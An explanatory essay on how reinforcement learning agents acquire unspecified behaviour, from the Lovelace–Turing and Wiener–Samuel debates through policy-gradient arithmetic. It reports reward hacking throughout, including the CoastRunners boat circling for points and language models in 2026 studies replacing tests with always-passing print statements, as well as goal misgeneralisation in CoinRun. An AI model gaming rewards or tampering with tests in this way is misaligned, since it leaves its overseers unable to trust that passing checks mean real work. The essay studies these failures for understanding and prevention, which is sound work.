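# Reinforcement learning agents that learn behaviour their designers did not specify

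## What does it mean for an agent to learn something its designers did not specify?

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and reward. The program tries something, a scoring process returns a number, and a piece of code adjusts the program so that whatever came before a high number becomes more likely in future. Engineers have applied the method to board games, robots and the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. It is attractive because designers don't have to write down how to do the task, and for many tasks nobody can. For the same reason, the finished program may do things that its designers never specified, didn't expect, or would have forbidden if they had thought of them.

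A robot vacuum cleaner that learns on the job can illustrate the basic terms. The robot is the agent, which senses its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, for instance a 70% chance of turning left and a 30% chance of reversing when the bumper touches a wall. The policy is usually a neural network, a large formula whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The reward is a number that the training process assigns to an outcome and tries to increase, here one point for every gram of dust that reaches the bin. The update rule is the code that changes the policy in response to reward. After each session, it adjusts the parameters to make the actions that led to a lot of dust being collected more probable. Policy gradient methods are the best-known family of such rules.

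Suppose that after a month the robot heads for the kitchen as soon as dinner ends. Its code mentions neither the kitchen nor dinner. The policy is π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s, and training looks for parameters that raise the average of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, the sum of rewards over a session of T steps. Neither expression specifies a particular behaviour. The engineers provided a sensor, a reward and a rule for adjusting the parameters, and the robot learned to go to the kitchen after dinner from the rewards it received in that household.

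The robot's experience has altered what determines its later conduct, so in a broad sense it has modified itself. Self-modification, in this broad sense, can reach four things:

- the agent's parameters;
- its scaffold, meaning the code, prompts, tools and stored memory around a model that turn it into an agent (a language model that saves a note and reads it back the next day has changed its scaffold);
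- its update rule, so that later experience changes it in a different way;
- its goals, meaning whatever it works towards.

Ordinary training is the mildest case because it changes only the agent's parameters, using a rule that people wrote and the agent cannot modify. An agent that edits its own code can change much more of itself.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's replies

Well before electronic computers existed, people were arguing over whether a machine can do anything its makers did not put into it. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Alan Turing gave several replies to this remark in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), some better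 than others.

Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had described the machines she knew about, and that the evidence she had gave her no reason to think they could learn. This fair but modest point leaves open what other machines might do.

Another concerns surprise. Turing answered the objection that a machine can never take anybody by surprise by saying that machines surprised him all the time. He conceded that they surprised him because he had calculated carelessly, and that this reflects no credit on the machine. But he argued that the objection wrongly assumes that whoever knows a fact immediately knows all of its consequences. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to study its answers and predict its reply to a number they had not yet tried.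 The program learned nothing, so people watching a machine can have no idea what it will do next even when a complete set of instructions for it exists.

Turing's best reply comes later in the paper, where he proposes building a simple "child machine" and teaching it with rewards and punishments. A reward signal makes the events that led up to it more likely to recur, and a punishment signal makes them less likely. He had tried this on one such machine and reported little success. He also noted that if the teacher has no other way of communicating, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. Everything else about the learned behaviour has to come from other sources, such as the machine's initial state, its surroundings or chance. Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, and he supposed that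 very many forms of behaviour would, so the teacher's approval does not determine which of them the search will find.

This led Turing to a puzzle. A machine's rules are supposed to fix how it will react whatever happens to it, so how can learning change them? His answer was that the learning procedure stays the same, and learning changes only temporary rules beneath it. He suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel. In the vocabulary above, the update rule is the constitution and the policy is the legislation currently in force. Turing added that the teacher will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside the pupil, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He found Lovelace's dictum a strange one to hold about such a machine.

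The parallel fits ordinary training well, but it fits less well once an agent can change its own update rule, which the designers meant to keep fixed. Turing did consider machines that help to write their own programs, and he placed them in the near future.

### Wiener against Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued against the popular view that nothing can come out of a machine which has not gone into it. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He argued that machines can and do exceed some of their designers' limits, which makes them both useful and dangerous. His evidence was an IBM checkers program that adjusted its own strategy and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could defeat the man who wrote it. Wiener thought the program was therefore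 no longer under its maker's "completely effective control".

The article raises two worries. The first is that people may understand what a machine is doing only long after it has finished, though Wiener conceded that they can probably understand any machine eventually. The second is that a machine may pursue a purpose its users don't actually want. A factory run for maximum output may ruin its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learns strategy from a war game may win on points while sacrificing national survival, if the scoring rules differ from what the country wants. Wiener advised being quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the purpose its users really desire. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, places that phrase near the start of the history of scientists' warnings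 on the subject.

Arthur Samuel, who wrote the IBM checkers program, answered in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his reply. Samuel wrote that a machine has no will and that, barring the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". (The quotation there omits the words "Wiener to the contrary", which Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* includes.) He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either those the programmer specified in advance or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer also specified.

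This argument is better than it may look. It is compatible with machines learning, which Samuel would hardly have denied. On this view, learning is another rule-governed process that a person started, so its products belong to that person. The argument depends on the word "subsidiary", and Samuel's own program is a natural test of how far that word can support it.

### What the checkers program learned

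The program looked several moves ahead, scored the positions it reached, and chose the move with the best outcome on the assumption that the opponent would always make the reply worst for the program. Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), defined the score as a weighted sum,

score = piece advantage + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆,

in which each f measures a feature of the position, such as how freely the pieces can move, and each w is the weight of that feature. (Piece advantage had a coefficient too, but learning never changed it.) Samuel supplied 38 candidate features, with 16 in use at any time and the other 22 in reserve. He did not supply the weights. He did not even know which of them ought to be positive and which negative.

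The program learned the weights by playing against a copy of itself. After each move it compared the score it had stored for the previous position with a new score obtained by looking ahead from the current one. The new score drew on more information, so if it was higher, the stored score had presumably been too low, and the features that had raised it needed more weight. For every feature the program kept a running record of how often its sign agreed with the sign of the error, and it reset the weights from those records. Features that repeatedly ranked last went to the back of the reserve list, and others replaced them. The opposing copy's weights stayed fixed during each game, but when the learning copy won, the opposing copy took over its weights.

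After 8 or 10 hours of machine time, Samuel's program played better checkers than he did. Its learning was erratic. In the first series of 28 games, at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and two of them later regained it with their signs reversed. Samuel had deliberately withheld standard openings, and the version that learned weights never came to play conventionally, as a human expert would. It opened weakly, played a good middle game, and after 28 games still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner.

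Taken literally, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" is false of Samuel's program, because Samuel could not have put in the weights it produced when he did not know them. He would presumably have answered that he put in the procedure that generates them, which is true. But "put in" then covers everything that follows from the procedure and all the games it ever processes, whether or not Samuel knew it. This assumes that to have the premises is to have the conclusions, which Turing had warned against. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky made a related complaint in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium* (1967). He attributed the belief that computers do only what they are programmed to do to a confusion of form with content, since a programmer must obey the grammar of the language exactly but can express ideas in it as loosely as they like.

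Samuel's position on goals is much stronger. The program could revise almost everything in its scoring formula, but not the assumption that it is good to have more pieces than the opponent. Samuel fixed the sign of that term by hand and regarded it as part of the instructions that define the task. He noted that if he had reversed it, the program would have played give-away checkers, where the aim is to lose one's pieces, and further learning could only have made it better at that. The program learned a strategy Samuel had not specified, but he had set the task, which supports his view that machines do not acquire goals of their own merely by learning.

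A footnote in the same paper complicates his argument. The procedure rewards agreement between earlier and later scores, and Samuel saw that a useless formula could achieve this perfectly. It could, for example, count the squares on the board, a number that never changes during a game and has no bearing on who is winning. The compulsory piece-advantage term prevented this, but Samuel could rule out square-counting only because he had thought of it first. Engineers now call the general problem reward hacking, which means raising a proxy score, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want, without doing what the score was meant to measure. Square-counting would have followed from Samuel's aims by rules that he specified, so by his own definition it would have counted as one of his subsidiary intentions, even though it would have been worthless to him. Tracing a behaviour back to the programmer's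 rules shows where it came from, but not that the programmer would approve of it.

Wiener drew broad conclusions from a fairly weak player. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, reports that the world champion won all four of the games he played by mail against Samuel's checkers program in 1965, and that the program had reached amateur level by around the 1970s. It could not invent features outside Samuel's list or change its method of learning, and Samuel could return it by hand to an earlier state whenever the learning went wrong. The program escaped his control, if at all, only in the sense that he could no longer predict its moves.

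The two men's views never converged. Commenting on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later concern with automation as almost paranoid and objected to people who blame the computer "for man's failings". But in Wiener's bottle factory example, the failing is the owner's, because he asked for the wrong thing. Wiener could have accepted Samuel's verdict on who was at fault without withdrawing any of his predictions.

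### Unspecified, unanticipated and unwanted behaviour

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three properties. Behaviour is unspecified if nothing in the design describes it. It is unanticipated if the designers did not foresee it, whether it turns out well or badly. It is unwanted if the designers would have ruled it out had they thought of it. Lovelace and Samuel were talking mostly about specification, Turing's remarks on surprise are about anticipation, and Wiener's bottle example is about what the owner wanted. The properties often occur together, but none of them implies the others.

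| Behaviour | Did the design describe it? | Did the designers foresee it? | Did they want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's program tries to stay ahead in pieces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Samuel's program arrives at its particular weights | No | No | Yes |
| Wiener's factory makes bottles until its owner is bankrupt | Yes | No | No |
| The robot vacuum goes to the kitchen after dinner | No | Perhaps | Yes |
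| The robot vacuum tips over a flowerpot and collects the soil | No | No | No |

The bottle factory is an unusual example because it involves no learning. The machine follows its specification exactly and still produces a bad result, so even a complete specification can lead to a bad outcome.

The best-known case of behaviour that was unanticipated and wanted comes from the game of Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals in the world, by four games to one, to the amazement of many (*Scientists in silico?*, 2017). At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professional convention favoured a lower line. Some expert commentators took the move for a mistake, but it proved strong, and AlphaGo won the game. No line of AlphaGo's code described the move, and nobody on the team could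 have suggested it, since none of them played at Lee's level.

Surprising behaviour is therefore not in itself a sign that something has gone wrong. If AlphaGo's designers could have foreseen all of its moves, they would not have needed it. But Go is an unusually easy case because its rules define winning completely. A reward for winning closely matches what the designers want, so an unforeseen move can be judged by whether it helps to win. The amount of dust in a bin is a much poorer measure of how clean a house is, which is why the behaviour with the flowerpot can earn reward without being what the designers want.

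### Three readings of the claim

When someone asserts that a reinforcement learning agent learned something its designers did not specify, the assertion may have any of three strengths.

On the weak reading, a behaviour is unspecified if the update rule contains no description of it. This is true of behaviour learned by the robot vacuum, Samuel's program, AlphaGo and almost any other program that learns. For example, a spam filter can learn to treat a certain phrase as a sign of spam even though its update rule doesn't mention that phrase. The weak reading is close to a definition of learning, although people sometimes present it as an alarming discovery about modern AI.

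On the middle reading, the designers also did not foresee the behaviour. Whether this is true depends on the designers as well as the machine, so it can vary from one team to the next. Samuel foresaw the square-counting formula, but it might have surprised a less careful programmer.

The strong reading holds that the starting model, meaning the policy before reward training, could not in practice have produced the behaviour, so training added something instead of making an existing tendency more frequent. "In practice" means that the behaviour was outside the policy's effective support, the set of behaviours that turn up often enough for someone to sample them. The full support is too broad a test because it includes every behaviour with more than zero probability, which for many policies is practically everything.

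As a single move, Move 37 satisfies the middle reading but probably fails the strong one. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, reported that the program estimated the chance of a human player choosing that move at about one in ten thousand. The estimate came from a network that had learned to imitate human games, and AlphaGo's reward training had started from that same network. Sampling the network 10,000 times in that position would have given about a 63% chance of seeing the move at least once, so the move was rare but well within the network's reach.

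If a behaviour takes 100 steps and the starting model has a one-in-a-hundred chance of getting each step right, the chance of the whole sequence is one in 10²⁰⁰, and no practical amount of sampling will find it. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, began from random play with no human games to imitate. Within three days it was good enough to beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. Random play gives every legal move some chance, so those winning games were in the support of the starting model, but they were far outside its effective support because sampling was so unlikely to produce them.

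The risk depends on the middle and strong readings. Designers can test for a behaviour, or forbid it, only if someone has thought of it, and where the middle reading holds, nobody has. If the strong reading is false, they can still sample the starting model heavily before training and examine what it does, because any behaviour that training could later make common already occurs at some low rate. If the strong reading is true, even unlimited sampling will not find the behaviour, because it first appears during or after training.

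## How does reward produce behaviour that the learning code never mentions?

Reward training can produce unprogrammed behaviour in two ways. The agent may try something by chance, earn reward for it and do it more often. Earning reward in one kind of situation may also change the agent's parameters in a way that alters what it does in situations that never came up in training. Both result from applying the same short update rule thousands or millions of times.

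### One training step

The robot vacuum earns one point for every gram of dust it collects. In each training step, the robot first acts, picking each action at random according to its policy's probabilities, so its results vary from evening to evening. Suppose it collects 12, 8, 8 and 4 grams on four evenings. The training process subtracts the average, 8, which leaves +4, 0, 0 and −4. Each difference is called an advantage, and it measures how much better an outcome was than the policy's usual result. The update rule then makes every action from the 12-gram evening more probable in the situation where the robot took it, and every action from the 4-gram evening less probable. The 8-gram evenings don't change the policy because their advantage is zero.

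In symbols, the parameters θ move by a small multiple of the policy gradient,

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ].

- J(θ) is the average total reward per session under the parameters θ, and ∇J(θ) is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises it fastest.
- E is an average over the sessions that the current policy produces.
- The sum runs over the steps t of a session. At each step the agent is in situation sₜ and takes action aₜ.
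- A(sₜ, aₜ) is the advantage of that action.
- ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction that makes the action more probable in that situation. The logarithm is there so that the average of many sampled updates equals the true gradient.

The small multiple is the step size, η, which engineers also call the learning rate.

The rule makes every action in a good session more probable, whether or not it helped. If the robot happened to spin round twice before leaving its dock on the 12-gram evening, spinning becomes more probable too. Over many sessions, spinning comes before bad evenings about as often as good ones, so the changes roughly cancel. Heading for the kitchen after dinner does bring in more dust, so it appears more often in the better sessions and keeps becoming more probable. The designers don't need to know which habits bring in more dust. The rule also contains no information about what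 the number stands for, so a habit that raises the number for a bad reason becomes more probable in the same way.

### A loophole that becomes rarer before it takes over

Suppose the robot can do only three things in an evening. It can vacuum the floor, which is what the designers intended, or stay idle in its dock, or tip over a flowerpot and collect the soil, which is a loophole in the scoring. The policy is a softmax, meaning that each action has one parameter θₐ and a probability proportional to exp(θₐ). Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the exact gradient for such a case. The parameter of action a moves by the step size times

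πₐ · (rₐ − r̄),

where πₐ is the action's probability, rₐ is its reward and r̄ is the policy's average reward. Here r̄ = 0.90 × 0.6 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.55. The last two columns of the table are per unit of step size.

| Action | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Change in its parameter | Change in its log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum the floor (intended) | 0.90 | 0.6 | +0.05 | +0.0450 | +0.009 |
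| Stay in the dock (idle) | 0.09 | 0 | −0.55 | −0.0495 | −0.086 |
| Tip the flowerpot (loophole) | 0.01 | 1.0 | +0.45 | +0.0045 | −0.032 |

The loophole's probability falls even though it has by far the largest advantage. Its advantage is nine times that of vacuuming, but the robot tips the flowerpot 90 times less often than it vacuums, so the loophole's parameter rises only a tenth as fast. Because probabilities must add up to 1, an action becomes more likely only if its parameter rises faster than the probability-weighted average rate for all three actions, which is 0.0361. Vacuuming's parameter does, but the loophole's rises at a rate of 0.0045, which is 0.0316 below the average.

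This reverses once idling has nearly vanished. With little idling left to lower the average reward, vacuuming's advantage shrinks towards zero and its parameter almost stops moving. For these rewards, a lemma of Mei and colleagues puts the turning point where the loophole is about three quarters as likely as idling. With exact gradients and a step size of 0.4, the loophole declines for nearly 400 steps, from 1% to about 0.46%, by which time idling is down to about 0.6%. The loophole is back at 1% after roughly 1,150 steps. About 400 steps later it passes 50%, and it continues towards 100%.

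Over the first 400 steps, average reward rises from 0.55 to almost 0.60, idling disappears, and flowerpot incidents become half as common. The policy eventually learns to tip the flowerpot every evening, but to someone who saw only those first steps, training would appear to be removing this behaviour.

The early decline depends on the update rule and the starting point. Mei and colleagues prove that if all actions start equally likely, the highest-reward action becomes more likely from the first step. Natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the update, changes each action's log-probability by its advantage times the step size, so it would raise the loophole's log-probability immediately, by 0.45 per unit of step size.

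In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models on programming problems and let them edit the code that tested their answers. In about the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but mostly with new checks that their own programs failed. They then went back to solving the problems honestly until about step 25, when they began replacing the tests with print statements that always passed. Both models showed this pattern across five random seeds. On easier problems, where honest solutions earned more reward, one of the two never returned to tampering.

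### Reward hacking

The learning algorithm is working correctly when the robot tips the flowerpot every evening. The fault is in the reward, which measures dust in the bin, while the owner wants a clean floor. In reward hacking generally, the proxy score matches the designers' purpose for the behaviour they had in mind but not for some other behaviour, and training moves the policy towards whatever scores higher.

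OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case. OpenAI was using the boat-racing video game CoastRunners to test learning algorithms. Most people take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would still reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than is possible by finishing the course normally.

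In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, training rewarded hitting targets, and the agent learned to circle. Circling is the better policy by score, so a stronger learning algorithm would have found it sooner or made the result worse. DeepMind (2020) treats the target points as a shaping reward, which is given for intermediate steps to make a task easier to learn, and notes that shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward assigns each position a value, such as its distance along the course, and rewards the change in value from one moment to the next. A boat that circled would then lose on the way back what it gained on the way out. CoastRunners instead rewards each target again whenever it reappears and subtracts nothing when the boat turns round.

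The post covers one agent in one game, but a theorem in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* suggests that such gaps are hard to avoid. The theorem concerns whether some change of policy can raise a proxy reward while lowering the true one. If the policy may be any mixture of behaviours, such a change always exists unless one of the rewards is constant or the two rank all policies identically. This is because average reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy does each thing. Outside those exceptions, some shift of probability raises one sum and lowers the other.

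The theorem does not show that training will make that shift. In the flowerpot example, the first 400 steps raise the share of evenings with a clean floor from 90% to about 99%, and further training on the same reward then lowers it to zero. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when training starts to do harm if an automatic checker passes or fails each answer. They assume that the checker passes every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of all answers that pass and q the share of passing answers that are wrong, so that correct answers make up p(1 − q) of the total. Training raises p. If p rises from 50% to 80% while q rises from 10% to 50%, the share of correct answers falls from 45% to 40% even though the reward has increased.

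In Moya and colleagues' analysis, two things determine whether q grows. Each update reinforces wrong answers that already pass, in proportion to q, so hacking tends to lead to more hacking. The parameter changes that favour correct answers over failing ones can also push q up or down, because they may favour passing wrong answers over correct ones, or the reverse. Growth is therefore likely in some conditions but not inevitable. Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record, with its prompts, answers and pass marks, looks the same whether or not the passing answers are correct. More monitoring of that record therefore cannot expose the problem, and somebody has to check a sample of the answers by other means.

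An unreliable checker is less dangerous when its mistakes are scattered. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training as natural selection among ways of answering. In this model, if the checker passes correct answers more often than wrong ones, wrong answers die out and the checker's errors only slow learning. If it passes wrong answers more often, wrong answers take over. A loophole is a kind of wrong answer that passes every time, so a checker that is accurate on average gives little protection against it.

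### How an agent comes across a rare behaviour

The exact gradients in the three-action example already take account of what the flowerpot would earn, even on evenings when the robot leaves it alone. Real training learns only from what the agent does. If a behaviour has probability p on each try, the chance of seeing it at least once in N independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

A behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000 per try, like AlphaGo's move 37, has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in 10,000 tries. The chance is only 9.5% in 1,000 tries, and it reaches 95% in 30,000. If the probability is one in a million, the chance in 10,000 tries is only 1%. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes about 3/p tries, where p is the probability per try.

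The formula assumes that p stays constant, but training changes it, often downwards. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski et al., 2026) analyses this for GRPO, a common method for training language models on tasks with automatic checks. GRPO samples a group of N answers to the same question and computes each advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. The model therefore learns from a group only if some answers pass and others fail. In the paper's simplified model, training on a group whose net reward is positive also lowers the parameters of every answer that wasn't sampled.

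A group may therefore cause an update without containing a rare kind of passing answer. If answers pass with probability μ and the rare kind has probability τ, the chance of this is

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N.

With μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, the chance that a group produces an update but doesn't include the rare answer is 49% for groups of 2, 92% for groups of 8, 72% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 256. Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually include the rare answer, so medium-sized groups are the most likely to train the model away from it without sampling it. Plyusov and colleagues worried about losing rare correct solutions, but the same arithmetic applies to a rare loophole.

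Once a group contains the rare behaviour, GRPO can amplify it quickly. If one answer in a group passes and all the others fail, the passing answer's advantage is roughly the square root of the group size, or about 8 in a group of 64. A model whose honest attempts keep failing will therefore learn a lot from its first successful cheat. *SimHack* (2026), which draws on 325 training runs on programming tasks, reports that detectable hacking starts sooner when there are more answers per question. The starting model's tendency to hack was not enough to predict when hacking would begin, because the timing also depended on the training recipe and on chance.

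Several theorems guarantee that softmax policy gradients eventually find the action with the highest reward, which in the flowerpot example is the loophole. Mei and colleagues bound how long this takes. They prove that, with exact gradients and rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward after t steps falls short of the maximum by at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point. In the flowerpot example c is about 0.0046, so the bound is roughly 47,000/t, which is very loose for a process that is more than half finished after 1,550 steps.

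Still, the starting probabilities strongly affect how long learning takes. Mei and colleagues took three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and gave the worst a probability of 94%. When the best action started at 5% and the second best at 1%, the policy was close to optimal within 100 steps. When those two probabilities were swapped, the policy spent more than 7,000 steps near the second-best action. The delay can be far longer in tasks with many steps. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct examples where even exact gradients need an astronomical number of steps. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) gives the intuition that progress nearly stops while the best action has a probability close to zero.

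When an agent learns from sampled rewards, chance affects what it learns. For a finite list of actions with distinct average rewards, *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proves that the plain sampled rule still reaches the best action with probability 1 if the step size is small enough, and *Small steps no more* (2025) extends this to any constant step size. More aggressive rules lose this guarantee. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) shows that an agent choosing between rewards of 1 and 0 has a positive chance of taking the 0 forever if it uses natural policy gradient with a badly chosen baseline (the number that the rule subtracts from each reward).

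Even the plain policy gradient rule can favour the wrong action for an impractically long time. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, studies a smoothed version of the rule with two good actions that earn almost the same reward and a number of bad ones. The policy drops the bad actions quickly, and in doing so it settles on one of the good ones more or less at random. Avoiding this requires a step size on the order of the squared difference between the two good actions' rewards, so a difference of 0.01 calls for a step size of around 0.0001. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) proves a performance guarantee for the ordinary step-by-step rule, which also requires a similarly small step size.

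These theorems cover small tables of actions, not large neural networks, and their guarantees hold only in the limit of endless training, whereas every real run stops. They still show that two runs with the same code and reward can end in different behaviour, so finding no loophole in one run is weak evidence that the reward has none.

### Bonuses, longer runs and opponents

Designers who want an agent to discover more can raise p, raise N, or change what they reward. An exploration bonus raises p by adding reward for trying unusual things. The simplest kind is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its probabilities spread out and so helps preserve rare behaviour, whether or not anybody wants it. In the flowerpot example, an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.1 slows the loophole's initial decline from 0.032 to about 0.009 per unit of step size. The policy that scores best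 with the bonus still tips the flowerpot about 55 times as often as it vacuums.

A count-based bonus gives the agent extra reward for reaching a situation, and the bonus shrinks each time the agent returns. Such bonuses suit small environments, but *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) describes simple counting as unsuited to large decision spaces. *Count Counts* (2025) attributes the difficulty with language models to the varying length of their answers and the huge number of possible answers. Almost every long answer is new, so simple counts barely distinguish one from another.

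A longer run raises N, but this helps less if p shrinks during the run. The 2023 proof for sampled gradients relies on the fact that no action's probability falls faster than in proportion to 1/t, which is just slow enough for the agent to try every action infinitely often. If an action's probability at step t is exactly 1/t, the agent will try it about seven times on average between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000.

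In self-play, agents train against copies of themselves or against other learners, as Samuel's checkers program did. A behaviour that was useless against an earlier opponent may win against a later one. OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place so that the other team could not move them. At each moment the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. During the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and neither team received any of this reward. The only other term was a penalty for straying too far from the arena, so the reward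 included nothing specifically for using boxes or ramps.

At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games the hiders learned to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them. Some 75 million games later the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and after another 10 million the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before building. The researchers thought this would be the last stage, but by 380 million games the seekers had learned to push a box up to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. The simulator let agents apply force to themselves even when they were off the ground, so a seeker that gripped the box beneath it could slide along with it. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

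Box surfing could hardly have increased the seekers' reward early on, while the ramps still worked. It became useful only after the hiders had taken the ramps away. By then the seekers already knew how to climb from a ramp onto something else, which presumably made the remaining steps far more likely than under a random policy. Batch size also mattered, since agents trained with batches a quarter of the usual size or smaller never reached the ramp-locking stage. When OpenAI replaced competition with a count-based bonus in the same arena, the agents moved objects around with no apparent purpose.

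According to Quanta Magazine, the team had predicted the hiding, the chasing and the forts but not the surfing. The forts are therefore unspecified but foreseen. Because the surfing was also unforeseen, it satisfies the middle reading set out earlier, and probably the strong one too, since untrained agents moving at random would almost never carry out the whole manoeuvre, though nobody measured how often they did. Surfing exploits a quirk of the simulated physics, but it is not a clear case of reward hacking, because the seekers did find the hiders.

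### Behaviour in situations that training never sampled

So far the agent has had to do something before training could reinforce it. Generalisation has no such requirement. Suppose the agent takes action a in situation s and earns advantage A. To a first approximation, the update changes the log-probability of another action a′ in another situation s′ by

η · A · [ ∇ log π(a′ | s′) · ∇ log π(a | s) ].

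The bracket measures how much the two behaviours depend on the same parameters in the same direction. If the policy were a table with separate parameters for every situation, the bracket would be zero whenever s and s′ differed, and training in the living room would not change the robot's behaviour in the bedroom. A neural network uses the same parameters everywhere, so the bracket is rarely zero. This is why a trained robot can cope with a room it has never seen, but it also means that every update changes the policy in many situations where nobody has scored the result. Language models show this effect too. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that hacks learned on a narrow task carried over to unfamiliar domains.

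Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the standard experiment on this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. The training levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers tested it on levels with the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before.

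This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, a term the researcher Rohin Shah proposed. In new situations the agent keeps its skills but appears to pursue something other than what training rewarded. Running to the right and going to the coin had earned identical reward on every training level, so which one the agent learned depended on which was easier for the network to pick up. The agent did not ignore the coin entirely, since it missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible.

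The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than just running to the right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, a second network used in training to estimate how much reward is still to come, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall. So the network that chose the agent's actions and the critic had learned different stand-ins for the coin from the same training.

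Goal misgeneralisation and reward hacking need different prevention. The CoastRunners agent scored very well on a wrong reward, whereas the CoinRun agent had the right reward and scored badly on it once the levels changed. Checking the reward function would therefore not have revealed the CoinRun problem, and the remedy was to change the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of them, the agent went for the coin far more often in the test levels, and more variety helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coin over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned to go for the coin by continuing to train on the altered levels without receiving any reward there.

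Varying the coin's position works well, but someone first has to notice that the coin is always at the end of the level, which is easy to see in a video game. Langosco and colleagues expect complex tasks to be full of such coincidences. They also found that an agent may favour a stand-in for the intended goal even when the stand-in is not perfectly reliable. They trained another agent to open chests with keys in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, the agent still collected them all before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were now useless.

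## Does reward training create new behaviour or bring out what the starting model could already do?

The hide-and-seek agents began by moving at random, so training must have built nearly everything they could do. Language models are harder to judge because, before any reward training, they have already learned to continue almost every kind of human text, including proofs, computer code and accounts of people gaming the rules. When a model solves a problem that it failed before reward training, it may have learned something new, or it may already have been able to solve the problem in one attempt out of 200. Researchers have tried to distinguish these possibilities mainly by giving the starting model a great many attempts.

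### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over the problems in a test. For one problem with success probability p it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula as for discovering a rare behaviour. Since nobody knows p, researchers generate n attempts (with n at least k), count the c correct ones and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

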